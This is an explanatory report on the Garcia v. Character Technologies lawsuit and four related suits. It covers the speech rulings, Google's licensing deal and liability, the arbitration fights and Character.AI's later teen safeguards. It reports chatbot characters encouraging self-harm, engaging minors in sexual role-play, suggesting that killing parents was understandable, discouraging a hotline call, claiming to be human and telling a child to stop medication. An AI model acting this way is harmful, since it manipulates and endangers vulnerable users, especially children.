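Defendants in federal court normally cannot appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss a case until the case ends. The judge can permit an earlier appeal on a debatable question of law if the answer could end the case sooner. In June 2025, Character Technologies asked to appeal early on the speech question. MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025) quotes the company's warning that the ruling might affect "the ability of millions of Americans" to use AI to get information. According to NetChoice, a technology industry group that supported both requests, Google also asked to appeal, over the claim that it had aided and abetted Character Technologies.

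In its brief supporting the appeal, FIRE made the fullest case against the order. It argued that arranging words into intelligible messages is the essence of speech, whatever tool does the arranging. It said the output involves human expression from both developers, who choose the training material and reward some kinds of answers over others, and users, who steer the conversation with their messages. FIRE also cited Garcia's amended complaint, in which her lawyers had blamed the defendants for their "words, what they said to Sewell", which is hard to reconcile with the position that the output was not speech.

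Center for Democracy and Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) made a more cautious version of the argument. The two digital-rights groups took no position on who should win. They cited ELIZA, an early chatbot that followed rules written by its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum. If a user mentioned a mother, for instance, ELIZA asked about other family members. Weizenbaum could not have predicted everything the program would say, because it often repeated the user's own words, but the rules still expressed his choices. The groups argued that the same is true of companies that train and instruct modern models, though they acknowledged that these models' output is less predictable. The comparison is a good answer to the idea that speech requires someone to have chosen each sentence, but it is less clear how far it applies to a model whose makers wrote no rule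 for the reply in question.

Conway's use of Barrett's opinion drew the most criticism. FIRE pointed out that Barrett was writing for herself, about facts that were not before the Supreme Court, and had said only that the answer "might" be different. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), a follow-up by Calvert, identified a deeper problem, which is that Barrett was asking whether a platform makes an editorial choice when software sorts other people's posts. Conway had already accepted that the rights at stake belonged to users who wanted to receive the chatbot's words. If so, it is odd to decide the question by asking whether the company made an expressive choice. There is no clear answer to this objection in Conway's order.

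Goldman thought the defendants were partly to blame. They had relied on listeners' rights, giving up some of their strongest arguments about their own right to publish and leaving the judge unsure who the speaker was. He was also uncomfortable with celebrating a listener's right to receive messages when this listener had allegedly become addicted to them and used them for self-harm. Still, he considered it plainly wrong to doubt that strings of words are speech.

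Several critics warned of the consequences if language models' output had no free-speech protection. In *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, reposted by Libertarian Guide, the law professor Jane Bambauer argued that Florida obviously could not ban ChatGPT from criticising the state's governor. FIRE added that people were already suing AI companies for defamation. Those suits make little sense if chatbots cannot produce speech, because defamation is by definition a kind of speech. These are strong arguments against a rule that no AI output is ever speech, but Conway did not adopt one. FIRE's better point was that she had offered no way to distinguish a chatbot's political commentary from the Daenerys character's messages.

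Before Conway ruled, a law clinic at the University of Colorado filed a brief supporting Garcia's position on behalf of three youth organisations. Grigic's *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case* gives the clinic's student attorney's description of the brief. The clinic argued that a model produces text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose, and compared this to copyright law, which does not protect work that no human created. The comparison is limited because copyright is a right of authors, and the company was relying on the rights of its audience. The clinic was more persuasive in arguing that the court needed facts before it could decide. How much a developer controls what a character says is partly a factual question, and in May 2025 Conway had only the complaint and the lawyers' descriptions.

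In *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project gave a different reply. They returned to the chatbot's design and said the core issue was whether the language model was a defective product.

Goldman rejected the distinction between design and content altogether. He argued that an app's design is part of its maker's expression, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. A federal court in Illinois had taken a similar view a month before Conway's ruling, in a case about the allegedly addictive features of the game platform Roblox. According to FIRE, the judge compared the plaintiffs' argument to a rule against ending chapters on cliffhangers. Conway did not discuss that decision, which did not bind her.

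Goldman went further on age checks, writing that the First Amendment categorically barred the government from requiring them online, "until we hear otherwise", so an app could not be defective for lacking them. On 27 June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites. A general chatbot service differs from a pornography site, but the ruling means that the First Amendment does not bar every online age-check requirement.

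Conway refused permission to file four sets of outside briefs on the appeal because they would not help her decide, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). Garcia's side argued that the speech questions might be important and controversial, but that answering them early would do little to move the case forward.

By 15 July, Conway had refused the early appeal. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she said that the case would continue even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the appeals court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations to review the ruling. FIRE had argued that a decision in the company's favour might end the lawsuit. No appeals court had ruled on the question in Garcia's case when the parties agreed to settle six months later.

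## Google's deal with Character.AI and the case for suing Google

Garcia sued Google as well as Character.AI because of the two companies' long history, from the founders' work on LaMDA to a 2024 licensing deal. In a January 2025 court filing quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), Google said it had "no role" in Sewell's death and did not belong in the case.

### From Google to Character.AI

Shazeer joined Google in 2000 and worked on the search engine's spelling correction before turning to language models, according to Moyo's *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (2026). In Garcia's account, the chatbot Google would not release in 2021 was LaMDA, but *谷歌Transformer之父跳槽OpenAI，沙泽尔究竟在想什么？* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, identifies it as Meena, an earlier Google system. Garcia also alleged that Google encouraged the two men to stay and keep developing the technology,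 and that they began working on their start-up before they left.

The two sides disagreed about why Character.AI's founders left Google. Garcia's lawyers quoted a 2023 podcast in which Shazeer said the founders wanted to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can". In a sworn declaration of August 2025, which Garcia submitted to the US Senate in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Shazeer said he had seen an opportunity to advance the generative AI industry. His lawyers said that Google's safety policies had nothing to do with his leaving. Both accounts could be partly true, since the founders could have been impatient with Google's pace without setting out to escape its safety reviews, even if those reviews were part of what made it slow.

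The disagreement over what the founders took with them mattered more to the case against Google. Garcia alleged, on information and belief, that Google's engineers had invented and first built the model behind Character.AI. Shazeer swore that his team developed a new model after founding the company. He said it drew on research he had published while at Google but contained no Google trade secrets, code or private data.

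According to Shazeer, Microsoft and Oracle provided the vast majority of Character.AI's computing power until March 2023. That May, after considering another provider, Character.AI signed a contract with Google Cloud that gave it access to the specialised chips that large language models need. Google also held a convertible note, a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Sewell had started using Character.AI in April, but most of his ten months on the service came after the contract was signed.

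### The August 2024 deal

The founders almost certainly left Character.AI for Google in August 2024, though some accounts say September. Harrison Dupré dates their departure to September, and a brief by Shazeer's lawyers gives both months. One of those lawyers declared under penalty of perjury that Character.AI published its blog post announcing the deal on 2 August 2024. *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* (Cai, 2024) reported the announcement the next day. Shazeer swore that he left in "approximately August 2024".

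Google received a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language model, so the start-up could keep using the model and license it to others. At the April 2025 hearing, the defendants told Conway that only Google had a licence. Google said it was hiring Shazeer and a small number of his colleagues, while Harrison Dupré writes that dozens of employees left with the founders. Character.AI had about 150 employees at the time. Its general counsel, Dominic Perella, became interim chief executive, according to Reuters.

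Character.AI did not disclose how much Google paid. The $2.7 billion figure comes from press reports and Garcia's complaint. Conway repeated it in her order but did not have to decide whether it was correct.

Bloomberg's *Character.AI Co-Founders Hired by Google in Licensing Deal* (2024) reported that existing investors would sell their shares as part of the deal. Shazeer later confirmed that Character.AI had bought back all its outstanding shares, including his own. Google's payment presumably funded the buyback. Google also gave up its convertible note, and it has since said it holds no stake in the company, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*.

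Character.AI lost its founders and part of its research team in the deal. Garcia's lawyers said the deal left a "shell of a company", which is an exaggeration, since Character.AI still had more than 20 million monthly users two months later. In its announcement, quoted in CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*, the company said it would focus on refining models and building new products, and might use other companies' models as well as its own.

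### A licence instead of a purchase

The deal was much like a sale of the company for investors, but not for anyone suing over Character.AI. If Google had merged with Character Technologies, the merged company would have taken on the start-up's legal liabilities, including any for Sewell's death five months earlier. If Google had bought the shares and run the start-up as a subsidiary, a judgment against the subsidiary would have reduced the value of what Google owned. Google instead licensed the start-up's technology, and Character Technologies remained a separate company with its own liabilities, so Garcia had to show that Google itself had done something wrong.

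US courts sometimes treat a buyer as the successor to a company whose business it has absorbed, regardless of the deal's formal structure. Garcia's claims against Google did not depend on this argument, which would have been hard to win while Character.AI was still running its own app under its own management.

The form of the deal also mattered in competition law, because companies must notify the US government before large acquisitions but generally not before taking a non-exclusive licence. Cai noted that regulators were already examining similar deals by Microsoft and Amazon. In September 2025, Garcia's lawyers told the court, citing press reports, that the Department of Justice was investigating Google's deal with Character.AI.

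Hiring people also differs from buying a company because the people can leave. Shazeer became co-lead of Gemini, Google's main AI model, but in June 2026, less than two years after returning to Google, he announced that he was joining OpenAI. 虎嗅网 reported that he would be OpenAI's head of architecture research. According to his declaration, he had spoken to OpenAI, Meta and xAI before choosing Google in 2024.

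### Google as a supplier of parts

Eight of Garcia's claims named Google. Google objected that five of them grouped all the defendants together without specifying what each had done. Conway thought the complaint was "not a model of clarity" but clear enough for Google to answer.

Garcia's first theory was that Google was liable as a component-part manufacturer, a firm that supplies part of a product. Under Florida law, such a firm can be liable if the part itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the firm substantially participated in building the part into the product in a way that made the product defective.

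Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to Character.AI, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. Google replied that she had not identified any proprietary Google part in the app or any substantial role Google had played in adding one. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reported that, after the ruling, a Google spokesperson repeated that the company had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

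Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the claim proceed but rejected one version of it. Conway reasoned that Google had not supplied a component if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to what Google had published. Conway compared this to an earlier case in which generic drug makers had copied a brand-name company's label, which did not make that company a supplier of the label. But Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed its own technology and gave Character.AI essential computing power, and Conway found this enough to suggest that Google had helped integrate its models into the app.

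Conway moves too quickly from computing power to models, since renting chips to a company does not mean helping it design what runs on them. She herself cited a case in which a seat maker had designed car seats together with the car company Saturn, and the court still found that the seat maker had not substantially participated in integrating them into the cars. The theory was therefore much stronger if Google's own model was part of Character.AI, an allegation Shazeer denied under oath three months after the ruling.

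Judge Conway had decided only that Garcia's allegations, if true, could make Google liable. But Garcia's lawyer, Matthew Bergman, called it "historic" that Google could be liable as a component manufacturer for supplying the app's digital infrastructure, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

### Google as an accomplice

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies. For this claim, she had to allege that the start-up committed a wrong, that Google knew about it, and that Google gave substantial help. Florida law requires actual knowledge, so it is not enough that a defendant ignored warning signs or should have known.

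Garcia relied on Google's own chatbot research to argue that the company knew of the dangers. Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a language model's words, and internal reports had allegedly found LaMDA defective. Garcia's lawyers later added a declaration from Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team. Gebru said she had warned colleagues in 2020 about the risk of extreme harm from releasing large language models to the public.

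Google denied knowing of any wrongdoing. It also argued that nobody can aid and abet a strict liability wrong, because strict liability does not require the maker to know about the defect. Conway disagreed, reasoning that a helper can know a product is defective even if the law does not require its maker to know. She held that the internal reports, if they existed as alleged, made it plausible that Google knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product.

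To support this, Conway cited a case in which a bank's own investigator had found unusual activity in a fraudster's accounts. The comparison is weak because that investigator had examined the fraudster's own accounts, while Google's reports were about Google's model. The reports could show that Google knew of a defect in Character.AI only if the two models were essentially the same or shared the same dangers.

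Google warned Character.AI in early 2024 that it might remove the app from its Play Store over concerns about teenagers' safety, according to a report in The Information described by Insurance Journal. The report was based on an unnamed former Character.AI employee. If the account is true, it would have been more direct evidence, because it means Google knew about problems with the actual product around the time Sewell died. But the same report said that Character.AI responded by strengthening its filters, which makes Google look less like an accomplice.

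The main precedent on substantial help was *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a claim by a terrorism victim's family that social media companies had aided ISIS by letting it use their platforms. The companies had offered ISIS the same service as everyone else. Conway treated Google Cloud differently because its services were available only to sophisticated customers and were "catered to fit" Character.AI's needs. She also noted Garcia's allegations about how much help Google gave, how long it lasted and how close the two companies were.

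NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), two industry groups, disputed this reasoning in a brief supporting Google's request for an early appeal. They argued that Character.AI had merely chosen and configured tools from Google's public catalogue, as any business customer does. If that counted as substantial help, they said, companies that provide web hosting, payments or login systems could be sued over whatever their customers built. This is a convincing objection to treating customisation alone as wrongdoing. The groups were less convincing on the rest of the claim, because an ordinary web host has not also lent its customer money and employed the customer's founders, and they did not address what Google allegedly knew.

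Shazeer's account of the company's suppliers also undermines the allegation that Character.AI "wouldn't be a product" without Google. The service had been online for about eight months before the Google Cloud contract, though Google's chips may still have been necessary for its later growth. Conway did not have Shazeer's account when she ruled.

### Google as a beneficiary

The unjust enrichment claim concerned what Google gained from Sewell's use of the app. Florida law requires the plaintiff to have given the benefit directly to the defendant, although the benefit can sometimes pass through an intermediary. Google said it had received nothing directly from Sewell.

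Conway ruled that Garcia could not recover for Google's access to models trained on users' conversations, because that benefit was indirect. But she could proceed on the allegation that Google had obtained the users' data, including Sewell's. Conway acknowledged that the evidence might disprove this. A licence to use a model does not necessarily include the conversations used to train it, so Garcia would have needed the terms of the deal or records of what Google received. The reported $2.7 billion is the most obvious sign that somebody profited, but it was not enough by itself.

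### The claims against the founders

Shazeer and De Freitas argued first that a Florida court had no power over them, because neither had done business in the state. Garcia accepted that they had no relevant personal ties to Florida, but argued that Character Technologies was their "alter ego", meaning that they controlled it so completely that its dealings in Florida counted as theirs.

This is difficult to prove, since people form companies partly to avoid personal liability. Garcia had to show that the founders controlled the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used it fraudulently or for an improper purpose, and that this misuse caused the injury. In May 2025, Conway found that some allegations in the complaint could conceivably support the theory, including that the founders had personally written much of the model's code and had formed the company to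 bypass Google's safety rules.

Both men also denied responsibility for the harm. De Freitas suggested that Garcia had named him in a "kitchen sink" effort or to pressure the other defendants, according to Law360. Shazeer said he was not liable, personally or as an officer, for harm from the company's services.

The co-founders asked again to be dismissed from the case on 19 August 2025, as MLex's *Character.AI co-founders argue they don't belong in Florida lawsuit over teen's suicide* (2025) reported. Shazeer's declaration described an ordinary start-up with a board, outside accountants, its own payroll and offices in its own name. Investors had put in about $43 million in 2021, which explains why Garcia's complaint gave a higher total than the $150 million raised in March 2023. His lawyers argued that the alter-ego rule applies only to companies based in Florida, and that even if Garcia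 could prove the company was formed to avoid another firm's safety rules, that would not be an improper purpose.

Garcia's lawyers replied on 8 September that federal appeals court precedent allowed courts to apply the rule to owners of out-of-state companies. They also argued that even if Shazeer and the company were treated as separate, an officer who personally directs wrongful conduct into a state can be sued there, and that Shazeer had launched the app knowing the risks. They cited a 2022 paper on LaMDA that he had co-written, which warned of the need for guardrails against harmful suggestions.

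The two sides disagreed about who controlled Character Technologies. Garcia's lawyers called Shazeer its majority shareholder and sole director, while Shazeer swore that he became a minority shareholder after the March 2023 investment. Both could be right about different periods, but the later period mattered more because Sewell began using the app in April 2023. The argument about Shazeer's personal conduct therefore looks stronger than the one about his ownership.

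In December 2025, Garcia was still opposing one founder's attempt to leave the case. Law360's timeline, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, lists no decision before the settlement a month later. A ruling for the founders on this point would have removed them from the Florida case without deciding whether they had done anything wrong.

### What Google's presence changed

Google's presence as a defendant probably made the families much more likely to receive substantial compensation, though this is an inference because the parties never disclosed who paid what. Character.AI had raised $193 million in its first two funding rounds, while Google had reportedly paid 14 times that for a licence and some staff. Shazeer understood that the start-up had enough money to run for several years after he left, but it entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026. The deadline for gathering evidence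 in Garcia's case was May 2026, so a trial and any appeals could easily have continued past the bankruptcy filing. A family with a judgment against Character.AI alone might then have had to compete with the company's other creditors.

Google also had reasons to settle unrelated to its chances of winning. A trial would have publicised its internal warnings about LaMDA and the terms of a deal that antitrust officials were reportedly examining. Neither Google nor the families said this influenced the settlement. Two Texas families had also sued Google, naming the same five defendants as Garcia in their *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas’ Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024), filed seven weeks after hers.

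Suing Google and the founders also gave Garcia's lawyers better access to evidence. A court can order an outsider to hand over records, but a defendant must also answer written questions about the case. By September 2025, Shazeer had produced about 430 documents. The lawyers had also questioned both founders under oath and obtained the licence agreement, Shazeer's Google employment contract and an early presentation to investors.

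Much of this evidence stayed secret. The public version of the lawyers' September filing blacks out long passages of the founders' testimony and how much Shazeer personally made from the deal. Garcia told the Senate that her lawyers had seen other statements Sewell made in the minutes before his death, but that she could not read them because Character Technologies claimed they were trade secrets.

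## The four other families' lawsuits, December 2024 to September 2025

Garcia's lawyers filed four more lawsuits over Character.AI before the January 2026 settlement, one in Texas in December 2024 and three in Colorado and New York in September 2025. Two families brought the Texas suit together, so six families, including Garcia's, brought the five cases that settled. All four later suits named Character Technologies, Shazeer, De Freitas, Google and Alphabet. Law360 lists its report of the settlement under the Texas case and under *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025), *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* and *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

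Only the Montoya case concerns a death, that of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta. The children in the other three suits survived, though one attempted suicide.

### The Texas suit

On 9 December 2024, two mothers, identified in court papers as A.F. and A.R., sued in federal court in Marshall, Texas (case 2:24-cv-01014). They sued on behalf of A.F.'s 17-year-old son, J.F., and A.R.'s 11-year-old daughter, B.R. The complaint has Garcia's case number on its cover and two requests for "wrongful death damages" in its text, presumably because the lawyers reused parts of her complaint.

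J.F. has autism, and his mother taught him at home. According to the *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas’ Deceptive Trade Practices Act*, he was kind and had never been violent before he started using Character.AI at 15. He then almost stopped talking, lost 20 pounds in a few months and had panic attacks when he tried to leave the house. He also harmed himself and attacked his mother when she took his phone.

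The lawyers blamed several kinds of messages. One character brought up self-harm, claimed to have done it too, and presented this as a secret it was sharing out of love. When J.F. planned to show his parents his injuries, a chatbot told him his parents did not sound like people who would care. His parents also found sexual role-play about incest that continued after he objected, attacks on Christianity, and a "psychologist" character that suggested they had stolen his childhood. Some replies were more responsible, and one character asked him to promise not to hurt himself again and suggested a hotline.

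Other characters attacked the family's two-hour daily limit on free screen time, and one suggested that killing parents could be an understandable response to such rules. Law360 put this allegation in the headline of its first report on the case. The lawyers used the message mainly as evidence that the product was defective, and none of the complaint's ten counts is specifically about incitement to violence.

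J.F.'s parents had banned social media at home and set his Apple device to block any app rated above 12+. Character.AI's rating let him download it without asking them. They took him to a psychologist and other therapists, who could not explain the change in him. His mother searched his phone twice and found nothing. On a third search, in November 2023, she found a message from him urging a younger sibling to download Character.AI.

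The complaint alleges that J.F.'s parents did not know he was using the app, but also that A.F. relied on its age rating "in allowing J.F. to download it". This inconsistency matters to the failure-to-warn claim. Both statements can be true only if A.F. relied on the rating indirectly, by trusting Apple's filter to apply it. Parental controls plausibly work this way, but the usual case involves a parent who read a label and was misled.

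The allegations about B.R. are much less detailed. An older child showed her the app when she was nine, at a youth group her mother had organised. She allegedly used it for almost two years, during which it exposed her to sexual conversations and led her to develop sexualised behaviour too early. Her mother found out in October 2024 and restricted her devices. Character Technologies later pointed out that the complaint did not identify any message B.R. had received.

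The company also disputed the dates. The complaint alleged that J.F. downloaded the app in about April 2023, but the company said it released the app on 23 May and that he opened his account on 1 July. It dated B.R.'s account to August 2024. The company acknowledged that the children might have used the service without an account or had other accounts. Its records therefore do not rule out earlier use, but they weaken the precise timeline in the complaint, which relies on how soon J.F. changed after he started using the app.

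Most of the claims resembled Garcia's, but the families added one under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law on collecting data from children under 13. Only B.R. was young enough for it to apply. The families also sued for intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Garcia had. Conway had objected to Garcia's claim because the conduct was aimed at her son rather than at Garcia herself. That objection would have had less force in Texas, where the mothers sued on their children's behalf.

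The families wanted compensation for the children's suffering and medical care, and punitive damages. They also asked for more drastic court orders than Garcia had. Character.AI would have to go offline for everyone until the company showed that it had fixed the defects, because it could not tell who was a minor without reliable age assurance. Google responded that it took a "cautious and responsible approach" to AI products, Michigan Public (2024) reported.

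### The arbitration dispute

Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the Florida case, but in Texas it asked on 10 March 2025 for arbitration, a private procedure in which a neutral person makes a binding decision in place of a judge and jury. MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025) reported that Google and the founders made the same request, arguing that the terms of service bound the parents even though the parents had not signed them.

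J.F.'s mother attached the company's motion to her written evidence for the US Senate, *Testimony of A.F* (2025). The company's argument began with the sign-up screen. In July 2023, a new user had to tick a box agreeing to the terms, which were linked just above it. By August 2024, a notice had replaced the box, saying that anyone who created an account was agreeing to the terms. A note near the top of the terms warned users that they were giving up their right to a judge or jury. The arbitration clause covered all disputes that "have arisen or may arise", which would include harm from before the user opened an account.

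Like Garcia, the two mothers had used the complaint to cancel any contracts their children had made. The company replied that the arbitrator should decide this issue. A minor's contract is valid until someone cancels it, so in the company's view an agreement existed and the children's age was only a defence to enforcing it. The terms also contained a delegation clause, which let the arbitrator decide whether the arbitration agreement was enforceable. Under Supreme Court precedent, judges must respect such a clause unless the other side challenges it specifically, and the mothers had rejected the contract as a whole.

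This meant that an arbitrator would decide whether the families had to arbitrate. The company had strong precedent for this, though it seems unfair to a child. It cited two federal appeals court decisions, including *K.F.C. v. Snap* (2022), which held that a user's youth was a question for the arbitrator.

The company's fallback argument, that the children could not cancel the contract while they kept enjoying its benefits, was less convincing. The company noted that someone had used B.R.'s account on 31 December 2024, three weeks after the suit began, and quoted the families' own allegations that both children would return to the app whenever they could. But the families had made those allegations to show dependency, which is weak evidence that a child freely chose to keep a contract.

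The parents replied that the clause was "buried" in the terms and unenforceable against children, according to MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025). But they said the defendants' "heads I win, tails you lose" strategy had left them no practical choice but to let an arbitrator decide. If a judge refuses to order arbitration, the company can appeal immediately, and the case must wait for the result. A.F. told the Senate that Character.AI had made clear the families would be "stuck in appeals for years" if they did not agree.

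Judge Roy Payne granted the requests for arbitration in April 2025. MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025) noted that his brief written order referred only to reasons he had given orally. A.F. testified in September 2025 that Character.AI had then refused to take part in the arbitration she filed to cancel the contract. She also said the company had made her son give sworn evidence while he was in a mental health institution, against his treatment team's advice.

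*Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay* (Mealey's, 2025) reported on 1 October that one of the two families had won a partial decision from the arbitrator and asked to return to court. Later that month a magistrate judge let one child's claims resume. *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) reported that the arbitrator had found those claims fell outside the arbitration provision, but did not name the child or say whether age was the reason. The other child's claims presumably remained on hold. Ten months after the families sued, the Texas court had not addressed whether the chatbot was defective.

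Other courts were less willing to send children's claims to arbitration. In *Bishop v. SZ DJI*, a September 2025 decision from the same federal district, a minor successfully cancelled an app's arbitration clause, according to *Arbitration in the Fifth* (2025), a review of recent cases by the law firm Haynes Boone. *Roblox Can't Get Teen Grooming Suit Arbitrated* (Field, 2025) reported that a California judge had refused to send a teen's case to arbitration, relying on a federal law against forced arbitration of sexual assault and harassment claims. The Texas families might have tried the same argument, but the Roblox case involved a human predator, and they would have had to persuade a court that the law also covered sexual messages from a chatbot.

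A.F. also testified that the contract capped Character.AI's liability at $100. The company's motion does not mention a cap. Terms.Law (2026), a website that rates companies' terms using automated analysis, found that the August 2025 version capped liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid, whichever was greater. That makes A.F.'s figure plausible, but J.F. accepted the terms two years earlier, and his version may have been different. Even if it included the cap, an arbitrator or judge would have had to decide whether the cap could limit a claim for injury to a child.

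### The Colorado and New York suits

The two Colorado families sued on 15 September 2025. Sources differ on whether the New York family filed that day or the next. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google face claims over child safety in Colorado* (2025) quotes the accusation that the defendants had seriously harmed "thousands if not millions of children". The Texas complaint had alleged thousands, and neither figure came from a count of injured children.

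Juliana Peralta, of Thornton, Colorado, died by suicide on 8 November 2023, almost four months before Sewell Setzer did. Her parents, Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta, filed a wrongful death suit, according to NTD's *Colorado Parents Sue Google and AI Product After Teen Daughter's Suicide* (2025). (Their lawyers' press release swaps the parents' surnames.) Montoya told The Washington Post that teachers had often called home to praise Juliana, once for rescuing a friend from bullies (*A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot*, 2025).

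The families' law firm, Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), alleged that characters drew Juliana into sexually explicit conversations and isolated her from her family and friends. The firm said she confided her suicidal thoughts only to the chatbots and told them several times that she planned to end her life, but the service did not intervene or direct her to help. If that is right, her parents had little chance to act, and the missing crisis response is more central to her case than to Garcia's, where the dispute was largely about what the character had encouraged.

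The second Colorado suit concerns T.S., a 13-year-old girl from Larimer County whose parents had taken more precautions than any of the other families. She needed a smartphone to run health apps for a medical condition. Her parents blocked internet and app access with Family Link, Google's parental control software, and checked every app she asked for. In August 2025 they discovered that she had still been using Character.AI. They alleged that its characters had held obscene conversations with her that left her isolated and confused. Character.AI had introduced a separate model for teenagers by the end of 2024, so if her use was recent, the case would also have tested the newer safeguards.

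P.J., the mother of "Nina", a 15-year-old from Saratoga County, brought the New York suit. She had thought the chatbots were a creative-writing aid suitable for 12-year-olds. She alleged that they engaged her daughter in sexual role-play and manipulated her emotions, and that Nina withdrew from family and friends. P.J. was already struggling with how much Nina wanted to use the app. In December 2024 she read about Sewell's death and permanently blocked the app. Nina then attempted suicide. She survived, stopped using Character.AI and, according to the lawyers, is back to her old self.

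P.J. also accused Google of fraud over the app's age rating in the Play Store. This claim was more direct than those in Garcia's case because it concerned Google's own conduct towards parents and did not depend on whether Google had helped to build the chatbot. CBS News reported that the Play Store still rated the app "Teen" in September 2025, while Apple rated it 17 and over.

In its announcement of the three suits, the law firm did not specify how much money the families wanted or what they wanted the courts to order. Montoya told CBS News that she wanted the company to make significant changes. All three cases settled less than four months after they began.

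### The five cases compared

| Case and state | Child's age | Alleged harm | Main claims | Stage reached before settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia*, Florida | 14 | **Death** by suicide | Wrongful death, defective design, failure to warn, negligence | All but one claim survived a motion to dismiss; both sides were gathering evidence |
| *A.F. and A.R.*, Texas | 17 and 11 when the suit began | No death. J.F.: self-harm, violence, psychiatric illness. B.R.: exposure to sexual content | Defective design, failure to warn, negligence, children's privacy | Sent to arbitration; one child's claims returned to court in October 2025 |
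| *Montoya*, Colorado | 13 | **Death** by suicide | Wrongful death, defective design | Early stage |
| *E.S.*, Colorado | 13 | No death. Obscene conversations, isolation | Defective design | Early stage |
| *P.J.*, New York | 15 | No death. Suicide attempt, sexual role-play | Defective design, fraudulent age rating | Early stage |

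## How Character.AI changed its service for minors, 2024 to 2026

Most of the conversations at issue in the five lawsuits took place before Character.AI had a separate service for teenagers. The company announced new protections in October 2024, the week Garcia sued, and added more over the next year. In November 2025 it began barring users under 18 from open-ended chat.

### Crisis messages and the teen model

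TechRadar reported that the suicide-prevention pop-up Character.AI announced in October 2024 relied on keywords. Keyword detection works best on direct statements, like those Sewell had made in an earlier chat with the Daenerys character. The pop-up would probably have missed their final exchange, which mentioned only coming home.

The pop-up also did not control what the character said next. Soon after Garcia sued, reporters at the news site Futurism found many characters devoted to suicide. Some had profiles advertising skill in "suicide prevention" but drew users into role-play that romanticised suicide, according to *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). When the reporters told one character that they wanted help from humans, it replied as if offended and discouraged them from calling a hotline.

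The separate model for teenagers followed at the end of 2024. The company said it wanted to make sensitive or suggestive replies less likely, even when users sought them, Axios reported. It also applied stricter classifiers, the programs behind its filters. Teenagers could reach only a narrower set of the hundreds of millions of user-made characters, according to company guidelines quoted by ConductAtlas.

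A stricter classifier blocks more harmful replies but also more harmless ones, so the company had to choose how many mistakes of each kind to accept. Some failures had nothing to do with that choice. Futurism found that predatory characters its reporters had flagged to Character.AI were still available after the company had promised changes. Users had started more than 80,000 conversations with one of them, called "Your Uncle". Its public profile openly described a sexual aggressor, so finding it did not require a sophisticated classifier.

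The teen model's main weakness was that a 13-year-old who claimed to be 18 still got the adult one.

### Weekly reports to parents

In March 2025 the company introduced Parental Insights, a weekly email to a parent that listed the child's average daily time on the website and app, the characters the child talked to most, and the time spent with each. The email did not include the conversations (Waters, 2025, *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns*). A parent could learn that a child spent two hours a day with one character, but not whether the conversations were sexual or about suicide.

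The teenager had to switch the feature on and enter the parent's email address, according to Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025). In September 2026 the company's safety centre still told parents to look for an invitation from their teen, according to ConductAtlas. This would have done little for most of the families who sued, because children who hide their use are the least likely to invite a parent to monitor it. J.F.'s parents in Texas did not know he used the app, and Sewell created a new email address to open a second account. The feature leaves out the chats, which protects teenagers' privacy and may make some more willing to sign up.

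### What outside testers found in 2025

The most detailed published test of the teen service is *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), which the US advocacy group ParentsTogether Action carried out with the Heat Initiative, another advocacy group. Adult researchers created accounts for five fictional children aged 12 to 15. They registered four under their stated ages. The fifth, "Olivia", told characters she was 12, but her account was registered with an age of 13, the service's minimum.

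The researchers chose ten characters for each child, each with at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to each character for 15 minutes and stated the child's age within the first five. They dropped 24 characters that gave repetitive or perfunctory replies and talked to the other 26 for longer. They counted 669 harmful replies in about 50 hours of conversation, or one every four and a half minutes.

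| Category | Harmful replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | Adult characters told children to hide a romantic relationship from their parents. |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | Characters claimed to be human or to feel abandoned when the child was away. |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | A character suggested faking a kidnapping. |
| Mental health risks | 58 | A character told a child to stop taking prescribed medication. |
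| Racism and hate speech | 44 | Characters responded sympathetically to racist or misogynist ideas. |

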